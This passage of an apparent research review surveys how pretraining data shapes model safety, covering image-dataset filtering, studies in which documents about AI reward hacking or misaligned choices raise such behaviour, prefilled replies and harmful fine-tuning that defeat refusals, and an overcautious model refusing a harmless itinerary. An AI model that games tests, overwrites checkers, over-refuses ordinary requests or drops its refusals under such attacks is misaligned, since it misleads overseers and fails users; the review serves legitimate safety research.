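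A quarter of the way through training, the 0% model produced pictures that LlavaGuard flagged 33.5% of the time in one run and 28.8% in another. By the end of training, both rates had fallen to 15.6%. A model that early in training should be worse at composing scenes, so LlavaGuard was probably reacting to malformed pictures. Finished models draw better pictures, but some of those still flagged may be mistakes of the same kind.

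### Why nudity responds to filtering and humiliation hardly does

The effect of filtering varied widely by type of harm. The last three columns show the share of all test pictures that LlavaGuard placed in each category.

| Category | Share of flagged training images | Output at 0% | Output at 1.21% | Output at 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71% | 4.54% | 5.07% |
| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98% | 5.47% | 7.11% |
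| Weapons and substance abuse | 37.5% | 2.92% | 3.72% | 3.68% |
| Hate and humiliation | 3.2% | 0.57% | 0.45% | 1.21% |

Removing the 1.21% of images that were unsafe cut nudity by 40% but did not reduce hate and humiliation. Those rose slightly, though the increase could easily be due to chance.

Nudity is visible in an image regardless of context. Pictures of clothed people don't show what the clothes cover, so a model needs examples to learn it, and a classifier can find most of those examples. Humiliation is harder to filter out because it depends on context. A laughing face is harmless at a party but cruel beside someone in tears, so a filter can remove every humiliating scene and still leave separate images of laughter and tears that a model could combine. *Deep Ignorance* drew a similar contrast between scientific facts and toxic language.

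The difference is smaller than it looks, though. Hateful and humiliating pictures made up only about 0.04% of the original corpus, so there was little to remove. For the 9.6% corpus, the researchers added equal numbers of repeated images from each category, which raised the share of hateful and humiliating pictures to about 1%. Output of such pictures then doubled, a slightly larger relative increase than for nudity. Measurements for this category are also less reliable, since *UnsafeBench* (2024) found that image classifiers often misjudge hateful images.

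Weapons don't fit a simple division between concrete and context-dependent harms. They are easy to see and made up the largest share of the flagged images, but removing those images had only a modest effect. The safe pictures probably still included kitchen knives, museum swords and hunters, from which a model could learn most of what it needed to generate weapons. Filtering seems to work less well when more of what an unsafe picture shows also appears in safe ones.

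By that reasoning, composition should explain pictures of humiliation much better than pictures of nudity. Yet in a sample taken shortly before training ended, 154 of the 609 pictures flagged from the 0% model came from prompts asking for nudity, more than from any other category. The model may have learned from nude images that the filter missed, or it may have drawn swimwear and bare shoulders that a strict judge counted as nudity. Looking through the 154 pictures would probably show which explanation is right.

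## Can harmless-looking text make a model more willing to do harm?

The image models drew unsafe scenes mainly because a prompt asked for them, so those experiments measured what the models could do. Text that no filter would flag may also affect a model's propensity to do harm. For example, news reports, research papers and novels describe AI systems that lie, cheat or resist being switched off, without helping anyone make a weapon. Post-training teaches a language model to answer as an AI system, and the model may then behave as AI systems do in its pretraining data.

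### Acting on a description

An early experiment by Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), *Taken out of context*, tested whether a description alone can change a model's behaviour. The researchers invented seven chatbots with one habit each. Pangolin, for instance, answers every question in German, and Albatross answers incorrectly. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 base model on descriptions of these habits, with no examples of those seven chatbots' replies. They then gave the model a chatbot's name and an ordinary question in English. To answer as Pangolin, the model had to reply in German without being told to in the prompt.

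Repeating the descriptions didn't work. A model trained on 300 copies of each one scored at most 6% across the seven habits, against 2% for an untrained model, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. With 300 paraphrases of each description, the model scored 17%. Adding examples of three other chatbots following their own descriptions also helped, but only alongside the paraphrases. Larger models were better at behaving as described, although even small ones could learn to recite what a chatbot does.

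GPT-3 had already learned German in pretraining, so the description only had to prompt the model to use it. Berglund and colleagues count this as a limitation, because a behavior that required a new skill would be a harder test. But the limitation doesn't offer much reassurance about safety, because lying and flattery don't require new skills either.

A second experiment showed how a description can affect later training. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA-7B, a small model, on all the descriptions and another copy on the same text without Pangolin. Both then went through reinforcement learning on a prompt that mentioned Pangolin and asked for a film review. The reward for a reply $y$ was

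$$R(y) = \text{sentiment}(y) + 10 \cdot \text{German}(y),$$

where the first term runs from 0 to 1 according to how positive the review is, and the second is 1 for a reply in German and 0 otherwise. The copy that had never read about Pangolin wrote ever more positive reviews in English and levelled off at a reward of 0.94. The other copy was replying in German 88% of the time after 500 steps, with a reward of 9.16. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model tries at least occasionally, and the description made the model try German.

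Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested the reverse inference, from behaviour to description. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three chatbots, then showed it a conversation in which its own earlier replies seemed to follow one chatbot's habit, and asked for its name. After replies in German, it was more likely to call itself Pangolin, the chatbot described as replying in German. It struggled to name the other two. Axolotl was described as favouring words that begin with vowels, but GPT-4o became less likely to give that name after seeing such replies.

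The researchers also trained GPT-4o in stages on replies with more and more of these words. A copy that had first been trained on the descriptions came to use the words more than one that hadn't. A description can therefore have little visible effect until later training encourages the same behaviour.

### Documents about cheating

Answering in German is harmless, so these experiments don't show whether descriptions can also teach bad behaviour. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in 2025, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task in a way that defeats its purpose, such as by replacing the program that checks an answer with one that always reports success.

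The researchers had a language model write two sets of documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. One set described a world in which Claude always cheats when it can, and the other a world in which it never does. The researchers continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that invited cheating, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications.

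| Model | No extra documents | Documents saying Claude cheats | Documents saying Claude never cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in the series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The percentages are the share of replies that a classifier judged to be reward hacking. Many of the criteria were vague, such as whether the language was "overly complex or pretentious", so the increases are more informative than the levels. The increases did not appear in every model, and Hu and colleagues could not explain why the second-largest model was an exception. Serious cheating remained very rare. After brief training on answer format, the Haiku model trained on documents about cheating tried to overwrite the test program in 0.09% of coding tasks, compared with 0.02% for the one that was not.

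Realistic post-training removed most of the effect. Attempts to overwrite tests fell to about zero, and deception returned to normal in all but one version of the training, where it rose from 0.1% to 1.5%. Small increases in milder reward hacking remained, though some may be due to chance. In a further test, as with Pangolin, the documents influenced models again once training gave them a reason to use what they had read. The models first went through supervised training that left almost no sign of reasoning about rewards, then through reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating. Those that had read about cheating became much more likely to reason about how to maximise reward.

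### Stories about AI in the pretraining corpus

Hu and colleagues used about 150 million tokens on a single subject, all at the end of pretraining, whereas such text is scattered throughout an ordinary corpus. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary pretraining by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI.

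The researchers started with 4,174 questions that put an AI in a difficult position and offered two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals, which the researchers call the aligned choice, or to its own, which they call misaligned. For 2,671 of the questions, they had language models write thousands of articles, stories and papers in which an AI faces a similar choice. They then added either the versions in which the AI makes the misaligned choice or those in which it makes the aligned one, bringing this kind of text to about 1% of the corpus. Other models were trained on the extra text only in a short stage after the rest of pretraining, and one was trained on a corpus filtered with a list of forbidden terms, which removed most discussion of AI.

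| Change to the training text | Misaligned choices before post-training | Misaligned choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Aligned AI added at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% |

A confused model picking at random would make the misaligned choice half the time, so the rise from 44.7% to 50.8% is weak evidence that the added text made the model more inclined to misbehave. The rate also stayed at 40% on the 1,503 questions for which the researchers wrote no documents. The 73.5% is much stronger evidence, and text added at the end also raised the rate on those other questions, to 68%.

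After post-training, models given accounts of misaligned AI at the end of training were worse than the baseline, while models given them throughout training were better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, though they have no firm explanation. Accounts of aligned AI helped in both cases, and far more than filtering did. The filtered model was only 4 points better than the unfiltered one after post-training, which fits the hypothesis in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering removes precise knowledge better than it removes propensities.

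Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance. The added documents also closely resembled the test. When the researchers instead added classic novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion, the effect was much weaker. They think the novels may have contained too little about AI behaviour, or that a small model may have been unable to apply a lesson from everyday fiction to high-stakes decisions.

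### How much later training leaves

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI repeated part of this experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. After pretraining, OpenAI trained the model on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, then on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. The model received no safety training that could have hidden the documents' effect.

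On the original multiple-choice questions, the model trained on extra documents about aligned AI did best and the one trained on extra documents about misaligned AI did worst, but the gap was smaller than in the earlier study. More realistic tests did not show this pattern. In conversations, both models did at least as well as a model trained without the extra documents. When the models worked as agents, for instance on coding tasks they could complete only by cheating, all three had about the same average score. On one test of concern for people's long-term well-being, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI did better than the one trained on documents about aligned AI.

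This supports the AI Futures Project's earlier argument, in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does. Although there are many films about robots, Claude behaves much more like the assistant Anthropic trains it to be than like a robot from one of them. The group, which writes scenarios about dangerous AI, also points out that Hu and colleagues' documents were unusually concentrated and that post-training removed most of their effect. Tice and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with this view because some of the differences survived post-training. But their post-training included no reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and its safety examples mostly concerned misuse and toxic language, not deception or the pursuit of power.

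Earlier documents probably matter most when later training is ambiguous. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. Some models first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All of them then trained on the same 8,192 harmless examples, in which the charter and the profit motive favoured the same ship. When the two motives later conflicted, the largest model usually acted on the one from its earlier documents. It followed the charter 90% of the time after training on the charter documents, and chose profit 92% of the time after training on the profit documents.

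Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter cut charter-following from 90% to 13%, even though the model had been trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so an evaluator who only asked about its principles would have missed the change.

Demonstrations also worked better than descriptions. Two of the charter's seven rules were absent from the fine-tuning examples, and training on documents about the charter raised the largest model's adherence to them from 19% to 53%. The gain was smaller when the researchers replaced documents that showed models following those two rules with general descriptions. A story that shows an AI system deceiving people may therefore have more influence than an article that says AI systems often do so.

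### Why a model may need to read about bad behaviour

If accounts of misbehaving AI can do harm, developers could filter them out, but critics argue that a model may need this text to recognise and correct bad behaviour. If a developer removes every mention of reward hacking, the model may take longer to find a way to cheat, but reinforcement learning on flawed tasks may well lead it to one anyway. It would then not have learned why developers object to cheating, or how a well-behaved system responds to a flawed test. It would also be of little use to researchers who study such failures.

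There is some evidence that it can. On a personality test taken before post-training, Tice and colleagues' filtered model scored higher on traits such as manipulativeness than the unfiltered one. They think the filtered model had learned little about how an AI system should behave, so its answers were closer to chance. A strict filter might also remove the kind of document that worked best in their study, which often describes an AI that considers a bad action and rejects it. OpenAI similarly suggests that training on descriptions of failures may make those failures more salient to a model, so that it learns good behaviour more efficiently from later training.

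Even if the critics are right, some explanatory text may not help. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents saying that reward hacking is acceptable because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. They hoped to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. If the model regarded reward hacking as acceptable, learning to do it might not change how it behaved elsewhere.

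The documents seemed to have worked in conversation. The model defended reward hacking even in a debate and judged its own cheating more favourably. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward it for cheating on coding problems with faulty tests. It learned to cheat faster than a model not trained on the documents and ended up more misaligned, with average misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. One of the misalignment tests gave the model a chance to frame a colleague for a compliance violation. The idea itself was sound, since stating in the training prompts that cheating was acceptable did prevent the wider misbehaviour.

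Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between reward hacking and misalignment instead of replacing it. In a separate test, documents that linked reward hacking to new ethical views led to those views after the same kind of training. Text meant to change an old association may therefore have less predictable effects than text meant to create a new one.

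### What a filter would do with these texts

Most of the texts in these experiments contain nothing that an ordinary safety filter is designed to detect. The last column below is a judgement based on the simple filters most developers use.

| Text | When models trained on it | Would a typical filter keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of chatbots (Berglund and colleagues; Imran and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | Yes |
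| Documents about reward hacking (Hu and colleagues) | Continued training of pretrained models | Almost certainly |
| Accounts of aligned or misaligned AI (Tice and colleagues) | Throughout pretraining, or only near its end | Mostly, except perhaps violent fiction |
| Some of the same accounts (OpenAI) | Between pretraining and post-training | As above |
| Charter and profit documents (Baines and colleagues) | Between pretraining and post-training | Yes |
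| Documents defending reward hacking (Jose and Stastny) | Fine-tuning of a finished model | Almost certainly |

Only Tice and colleagues varied the text from the start of pretraining. The other experiments used concentrated sets of text later in training, so their effects are probably larger than the same sentences would have if scattered through a large corpus.

A developer could write a filter for text about AI, as Tice and colleagues did, but it would be crude. Theirs flagged 9.3% of the pretraining corpus, including much writing on science, software and military matters. One flagged excerpt is mostly a podcast host's advertisement for a free networking course. The researchers accepted such mistakes to catch nearly all the text about AI, and they consider the method unsuitable for training real products.

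### Losing refusals to harmless training

Fine-tuning a finished model on harmless text can also make it more willing to give harmful answers, even if the text has nothing to do with AI or harm. Companies and users often train finished models further on material such as programming exercises. Tice and colleagues cite studies going back to 2023 in which safeguards from post-training broke down after extra training on harmless tasks.

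The likely reason is that replies in ordinary training examples nearly always comply with the user's request, such as for a program or a summary. Each example makes a compliant reply slightly more probable, and without refusals in the data, nothing counteracts this effect. A filter that checks examples one at a time has no basis for removing any of them, because each is a good answer to a reasonable request.

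To give a harmful answer, a model has to comply and also get the answer right:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{no refusal}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no refusal}).$$

Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests but would answer 60% of them correctly if it didn't refuse. It therefore gives a correct harmful answer 0.6% of the time. If harmless training lowers its refusal rate to 70%, that figure rises thirtyfold to 18%, even though the model has gained no dangerous knowledge. With the same drop in refusals, a model that had never learned the relevant facts, and would get only 2% right, would go from 0.02% to 0.6%.

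If a model gives correct dangerous answers after training on harmless text, it already had the capability, and its refusals had been hiding it. This is probably why such training worked on the filtered model in MedSafetyWorld but not on those in *Deep Ignorance*.

Experiments on models' internal workings also separate knowledge from willingness. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that three open models rely on when they comply with harmful requests. Zeroing about one in 100,000 to 200,000 weights greatly reduced harmful answers, even when an attacker wrote the start of the reply, and left most other abilities largely intact. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples restored most of the harmful answers, which suggests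 the models had kept the underlying knowledge.

Some effects of post-training are harder to undo than refusals. Tice and colleagues trained their finished models further on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and the rates of misaligned choices stayed roughly where post-training had left them. An earlier draft reported the opposite. After about 120 million tokens of similar training, the models that had read about misaligned AI returned most of the way to their rates from before post-training. Both versions measured which of two actions a model chose, so neither shows whether the models would still have refused a dangerous request.

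## What can be done besides removing unsafe text?

Filtering leaves many dangerous facts in a corpus because they also have good uses, and training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals to share them. Several research groups have therefore tried to change what a model does with dangerous knowledge, mostly by adding text to its training data.

### Writing a verdict after every passage

The remedy that Li and colleagues tested in MedSafetyWorld is safety reflection pretraining, in which a model learns to judge text while it learns to predict it. They prepare the data in five steps:

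1. A program splits each document into segments of whole sentences, with at most about 100 words in each.
2. A small classifier labels every segment as safe or unsafe, and names the type of harm if it is unsafe.
3. The program inserts this verdict after the segment, between two markers that set it apart from ordinary text.
4. After an unsafe verdict, the program adds the marker that ends a document, so that the model learns to stop there.
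5. Post-training repeats the format. Each sample reply opens with a verdict on the user's request and has another after every segment.

If an attacker asks how to make someone faint and starts the reply with "Mix quellane with", the model may finish the sentence, but it should then label the reply unsafe and stop. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a model was asked how to break into a car. It wrote one garbled step, labelled it a non-violent crime and ended the reply.

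A verdict at the end of a segment can come too late when the answer is short. "Drug B", for example, is a complete answer to a question about heart failure. For such answers, the protection depends mostly on the verdict about the request, which comes first.

### Results in the invented world

Li and colleagues trained the reflecting model on the same facts as the filtered one. When the tester began the reply, the reflecting model gave correct harmful answers to 7.60% of the questions, compared with 30.60% for the filtered model. After harmless fine-tuning, the rates were 2.20% and 43.20%. The reflecting model also answered 75.00% of permitted questions correctly, compared with 53.89% when the wider filter deleted every mention of harm. In the two-step world, reflections in pretraining cut the rate of harmful answers from 64.20% to 16.80%.

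The verdicts had to be in the pretraining text as well. A model that learned them only in post-training named a correct drug 44.20% of the time when the tester supplied a favourable verdict, worse than the plain filtered model.

Some of the improvement may have come from learning which outcomes were randomly labelled "unsafe" in that world. If the verdicts followed those labels, the reflecting model's pretraining data marked each dangerous outcome as unsafe thousands of times, whereas the filtered model had to learn the distinction mainly from refusals in post-training. Giving the filtered model the same information in another form would show how much the habit of checking adds.

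### Results on web text

Li and colleagues also trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They took 330 harmful requests, wrote the first 20 characters of a compliant answer to each, and let the models continue. Another language model judged whether the replies complied in an unsafe way.

| Verdicts in pretraining? | Verdicts in post-training? | Unsafe compliance |
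|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.24% |
| Yes | No | 65.45% |
| No | Yes | 17.68% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.47% |

Adding verdicts only to the pretraining data had no effect, because ordinary post-training contains no verdicts and the model stopped writing them. Adding them only in post-training produced about 82% of the total improvement.

That matters because pretraining uses much more data than post-training. The researchers' labelling system takes about 3,200 hours of processor time to label 100 billion tokens. At the same rate, the 23.8 trillion tokens used for Beam would take about 760,000 hours. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models may need verdicts only in the later part of pretraining, because among models that learned verdicts in post-training, the larger ones were much better at recognising unsafe text. Even at 4 billion weights, the largest size tested, these models still lagged behind.

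The 1.7-billion-weight model recognised 91.22% of unsafe replies, up from 80.35% with post-training alone, and was less likely to stop writing verdicts under attack. It averaged 46.77% on six tests of general knowledge and common sense, compared with 47.56% for the ordinary model, and did not refuse more harmless requests than that model did.

Frequent verdicts seem to work better than rare ones. Among smaller models, unsafe compliance was 21.21% with a verdict at least every 100 words and 33.03% with one every 1,000. The trend was uneven, though, with the worst result, 39.39%, at 300 words.

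### When outsiders control the fine-tuning

Li and colleagues designed the method for a company that hosts its own model. When customers submit data for fine-tuning, the company mixes in about 30 of its own examples with verdicts. It also ends every prompt with the marker that opens a verdict, which pushes the model to begin its response with one. Someone who downloads the weights can omit both measures.

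| Fine-tuning data | Unsafe compliance with both measures | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless maths problems | 0.00% | 20.75% |
| Harmful requests with harmful answers | 7.00% | 79.50% |

A version that added to each verdict a short hint about what the text would say next cut unsafe compliance to 0.30% when the tester wrote the start of the reply. But after training on maths problems without the safeguards, unsafe compliance on direct requests rose from 0.00% to 33.50%.

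Safety reflections therefore block the use of a capability without removing it. In the invented world, the reflecting model had learned from the same dangerous facts as the filtered model and still did well on permitted questions. The 20.75% fits this account, because maths problems can't teach a model how to hurt people. But the judge also counted vague replies that only showed willingness, so the figure is better evidence of lost restraint than of accurate dangerous knowledge. The 79.50% is harder to interpret, since the harmful examples may have taught the model some of the content.

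A good block may be enough for a company that controls access to its model, but it offers little protection against a determined attacker if anyone can download the model.

### SafeLM's four steps

*Safety Pretraining* combines several ways of replacing or marking unsafe text. The researchers trained a classifier on 10,000 examples that GPT-4 had labelled, and used it with a larger language model to score web documents from 0, for the safest, to 5. They then built the corpus for SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights, in four steps:

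1. **Filtering** separates safe documents from unsafe ones.
2. **Rephrasing** turns documents with scores of 1 to 3 into text that explains the risks.
3. **Refusal training** turns documents with scores of 4 and 5 into conversations in which one speaker declines a harmful request, and into educational articles about why such requests are wrong.
4. **Tagging** inserts a warning tag at random places in unsafe passages, at about 5% of positions.

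A procedure called SafeBeam uses the warning tag to guide the model as it writes a reply. It keeps several possible continuations and checks how likely the model is to produce the tag next after each one. It then discards the half with the highest probabilities and continues with the most natural of the rest.

The researchers added the components one at a time. After safety post-training and then fine-tuning on maths problems, the models complied with harmful requests at these rates:

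| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rephrased documents added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Educational articles added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added | About 8% |

The second row is directly relevant to safe-only corpora because the strictest filter made the model slightly more compliant. The researchers attribute this to the model not learning how to respond to unsafe text it has never seen. A model trained only on safe text could therefore comply more often and still know less. This is compatible with the success of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, which measured whether models knew the right answers, not whether they were willing to give them.

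When Li and colleagues wrote the start of the model's reply, SafeLM complied unsafely 60.91% of the time, against 7.47% for their own model with reflections. But SafeLM had trained on six times as many tokens and had gone through different post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either method. The extra training probably explains SafeLM's higher general score of 51.73%, and may also have made it better at writing a coherent harmful answer. Li and colleagues also ran this test without SafeBeam, which the tags depend on. In a separate test after harmful fine-tuning, SafeLM's rate was still above 60% with SafeBeam.

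Evidence on whether SafeLM refuses too much is mixed. *Safety Pretraining* found that its method made a model more helpful with harmless requests that sound harmful. Li and colleagues found that SafeLM refused more ordinary requests than their other models. For example, it refused to write a Shakespearean-style itinerary for a trip to Japan on the grounds that the style was culturally inappropriate.

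### When to introduce the new text

SafeLM's developers used the modified corpus from the start of pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* tested later starts with the same kinds of data, training each model on 600 billion tokens. The models trained on safe-only text until the researchers introduced rephrased documents, refusals and, in some versions, tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. A fourth group trained on safe-only text throughout.

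With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest immediately after pretraining, and those trained on safe-only text throughout were the least safe. After fine-tuning on maths, a start at 20% worked best. SafeBeam generally worked best with tags from the beginning, perhaps because this gave the model longer to associate them with unsafe text. But SafeBeam worked better with the later starts against prompts optimised to defeat the model.

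An earlier start also meant more rephrased text and refusals in total, so the models differed in more than timing. The researchers acknowledge this but point out that more such text did not consistently make models safer. Their error bars for attack success come from sampling replies repeatedly, so they don't show how much the results would vary if someone repeated the pretraining.

Safe-only training may also reduce a model's general knowledge. On a trivia test, the model that saw the new material from the start scored 12.7%, compared with 6.0% for the safe-only model. Averaged over seven tests, the difference was only about one percentage point. The unsafe documents may contain many ordinary facts that rephrasing preserves, or the rewritten text may be easier to learn from.

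### An argument for keeping some toxic text

If a model needs some experience of bad text to avoid producing it, a developer might do better to leave some in. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, a separate group from the creators of MedSafetyWorld, tested this with toxic language. Their idea concerns how a model represents concepts. If each concept $i$ corresponds to a direction $v_i$ of length 1 in the model's internal state, its entanglement is

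$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

An entanglement value near 1 means that a push along this direction also strongly changes some other concept, while a value near 0 means that the concept can be adjusted almost alone. In tiny artificial models, a pattern that was rare in the training data had high entanglement, which fell as the pattern became more common. A model trained on little toxic text may similarly entangle toxicity with other concepts, so that suppressing it damages ordinary language.

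The researchers then trained models with about 1 billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They steered the finished models away from toxicity by adjusting the models' internal states during text generation. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100.

| Treatment of the finished model | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
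|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Prompt asking for respectful language | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Training on preferred replies | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

Toxic text in the pretraining data made the untreated model worse but every treatment more effective. Strong steering gave the model trained with toxic text a toxicity score of 2.63, but raised its prediction loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23. Weak steering is a better basis for comparison. It gave the same model a score of 16.25 and a loss of 2.65, both better than the strongly steered clean model's 19.82 and 2.88. On a second set of prompts, however, the strongly steered clean model was less toxic, scoring 13.33 against 20.09. Steering became less effective when toxic text exceeded 10% of the data.

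*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), which describes another way to build safety into pretraining, similarly warns that simple filtering can leave a model unable to handle unsafe input. But Rathi and Radford found that removing medical tokens made it easier to teach their model to refuse medical questions, which suggests that filtering doesn't always have this effect.

The difference may lie in what the developer wants to prevent. *Deep Ignorance* proposes that filtering removes precise knowledge better than it removes propensities. If so, a developer loses little by keeping some abusive language, which can help a model recognise abuse. But a model trained on instructions for making weapons may learn them. Steering would then be the only safeguard, and anyone with the weights could switch it off. Li, Chen and colleagues studied only toxicity, so their results don't support keeping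 dangerous instructions in a corpus.

### Moving safety to another model

Building a model like SafeLM means pretraining from scratch, and the result may be less capable than its rivals. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tried to transfer SafeLM's resistance to fine-tuning to ordinary models. The ordinary model, or student, writes its own replies to prompts from SafeLM's safety data. At each position $l$, SafeLM, the teacher, supplies its own probabilities for the next token, and training reduces

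$$\sum_l \sum_v p_l(v) \log \frac{p_l(v)}{q_l(v)},$$

where $p_l(v)$ is the student's probability for token $v$ and $q_l(v)$ is the teacher's. The sum is large when the student favours words to which the teacher gives little probability. A second part of the training uses ordinary instructions to preserve the student's other abilities.

| Model with 1.7 billion weights | Attack success before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on maths | General score |
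|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.42% |
| Ordinary model with safety post-training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.00% |
| Ordinary model taught by SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.20% |

SafeLM's 0.80% can't be compared directly with the 60.91% that Li and colleagues measured, because the tests were very different. Shang and colleagues sent harmful requests without writing the start of the reply, which makes it much easier for the model to refuse.

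SafeLM's general score is also lower than *Safety Pretraining* would suggest, as that paper reports no loss of performance on general tasks. But *Safety Pretraining* compared SafeLM with models trained the same way on ordinary web data, while Shang and colleagues compared it with a separately released model of the same design.

The transfer worked only when the student wrote the replies. When it trained on replies written by SafeLM instead, its attack success rate after fine-tuning was 15.47%, slightly worse than with ordinary post-training. The teacher's replies seldom contain the student's own mistakes, so the student gets little practice correcting them.

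The method helped students from a different model family less, reducing the rate after fine-tuning from 16.66% to 11.86% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Deliberate attacks also weakened the protection. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the 1.7-billion-weight student complied with a separate set of harmful questions 51.00% of the time, compared with 57.40% for the ordinary model. At 20% and above, the two were about equally unsafe, although SafeLM itself still complied only 23.20% of the time at 20%.

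Shang and colleagues also used a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* as a teacher to make another model, the student, worse at dangerous biology. After fine-tuning on maths, the student's score on the biology test rose only from 31.32% to 31.97%, while the score of a model treated with a standard unlearning method rose from 28.07% to 36.25%. This is a mild test, because maths problems cannot supply the missing biology. Training on scientific papers would better test whether the student had lost the knowledge.

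### Adding safety between pretraining and post-training

In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had pretrained models write their own further training data, which avoided both a new pretraining run and a special teacher. Each model wrote about safe and unsafe requests in a common format that covered the user's goal, the relevant facts and the likely consequences of answering, then wrote out its reasoning and an answer. A judge model rejected poor examples, and the researchers trained the original model on the remaining 200 million or so tokens.

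The researchers then fine-tuned the models on general tasks with no safety examples. Afterwards, a model with 4 billion weights that had gone through the extra stage complied with 7.6% of harmful requests, compared with 13.6% without that stage. When the extra stage used SafeLM's data instead, the rate was 17.3%. This kind of data gave no lasting protection when the researchers added it after pretraining, so SafeLM's own resistance to fine-tuning may depend on seeing it throughout pretraining.

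Training on unsafe requests alone reduced attack success to zero, but the model refused far too many harmless requests. A mixture with 25% unsafe requests worked best overall. Zhao and colleagues tested harmful requests and prompts designed to get round refusals, but their later training used no deliberately harmful data, the kind that defeated safety reflections most thoroughly.

### What each method leaves in the model

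All of these methods except removing a whole subject leave most dangerous knowledge in place, and their protection depends on what later users can change.

| Method | What it removes | Main cost | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reflections | Nothing beyond any separate filtering | Labelling the corpus | Fine-tuning without verdicts |
| SafeLM's four steps | Some unsafe passages, but not most of their facts | Rewriting about 100 billion tokens, and perhaps more refusals | Writing the start of the reply, or harmful fine-tuning |
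| Some toxic text, then steering | Nothing | A more toxic untreated model | Switching off the steering |
| Transfer from SafeLM | Nothing | Running two models during training | Fine-tuning data that is at least 20% harmful |
| Safety mid-training | Nothing | Writing and checking about 200 million tokens | Unknown for harmful fine-tuning |
| Removing a whole subject | Most knowledge of the subject | Legitimate uses of that knowledge | Enough new text on the subject, in training or in the prompt |

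## What can controlled experiments show about real training corpora?

How much developers should spend on these methods depends on how often models trained on real text work out harmful answers from safe passages. So far, experiments have mostly shown whether a model can do this at all, which is an easier question.

### Three claims and the evidence they need

Arguments about safe-only corpora often run together three claims:

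- Unsafe generalisation from safe text is possible.
- It happens in models trained on real corpora.
- It adds a stated amount of risk.

MedSafetyWorld, built by Li and colleagues, is a clean example that proves unsafe generalisation from safe-only pretraining data is possible. The proof holds however unrealistic that world is, but it doesn't show how often the same thing happens elsewhere.

To show that unsafe generalisation happens with real corpora, researchers need a model trained on filtered real text to give a correct harmful answer that no document left after filtering states. The Navier–Stokes solution meets the equivalent standard for a harmless conclusion, but none of the filtering experiments tested for a harmful one.

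A stated amount of risk requires a comparison. Suppose $n$ people try to cause a harm. Let $p_1$ be their chance of success with a model trained on a safe-only corpus, and $p_0$ their chance with a similar model that can't combine the safe facts. Unsafe generalisation then adds

$$n(p_1 - p_0)$$

successful attempts. If 1,000 people tried and their chance rose from 2.0% to 2.3%, there would be three more successes. The 30.60% from MedSafetyWorld is not an estimate of any of these quantities. Some people could have found the answer with a search engine, and others would have failed even with the answer in hand. Measuring the difference would take trials in which people attempt harmless stand-in tasks with one model or the other.

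### How an invented world differs from a real corpus

MedSafetyWorld differs from real training conditions in at least five ways that affect how far its results carry over.

| | MedSafetyWorld | Real models | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
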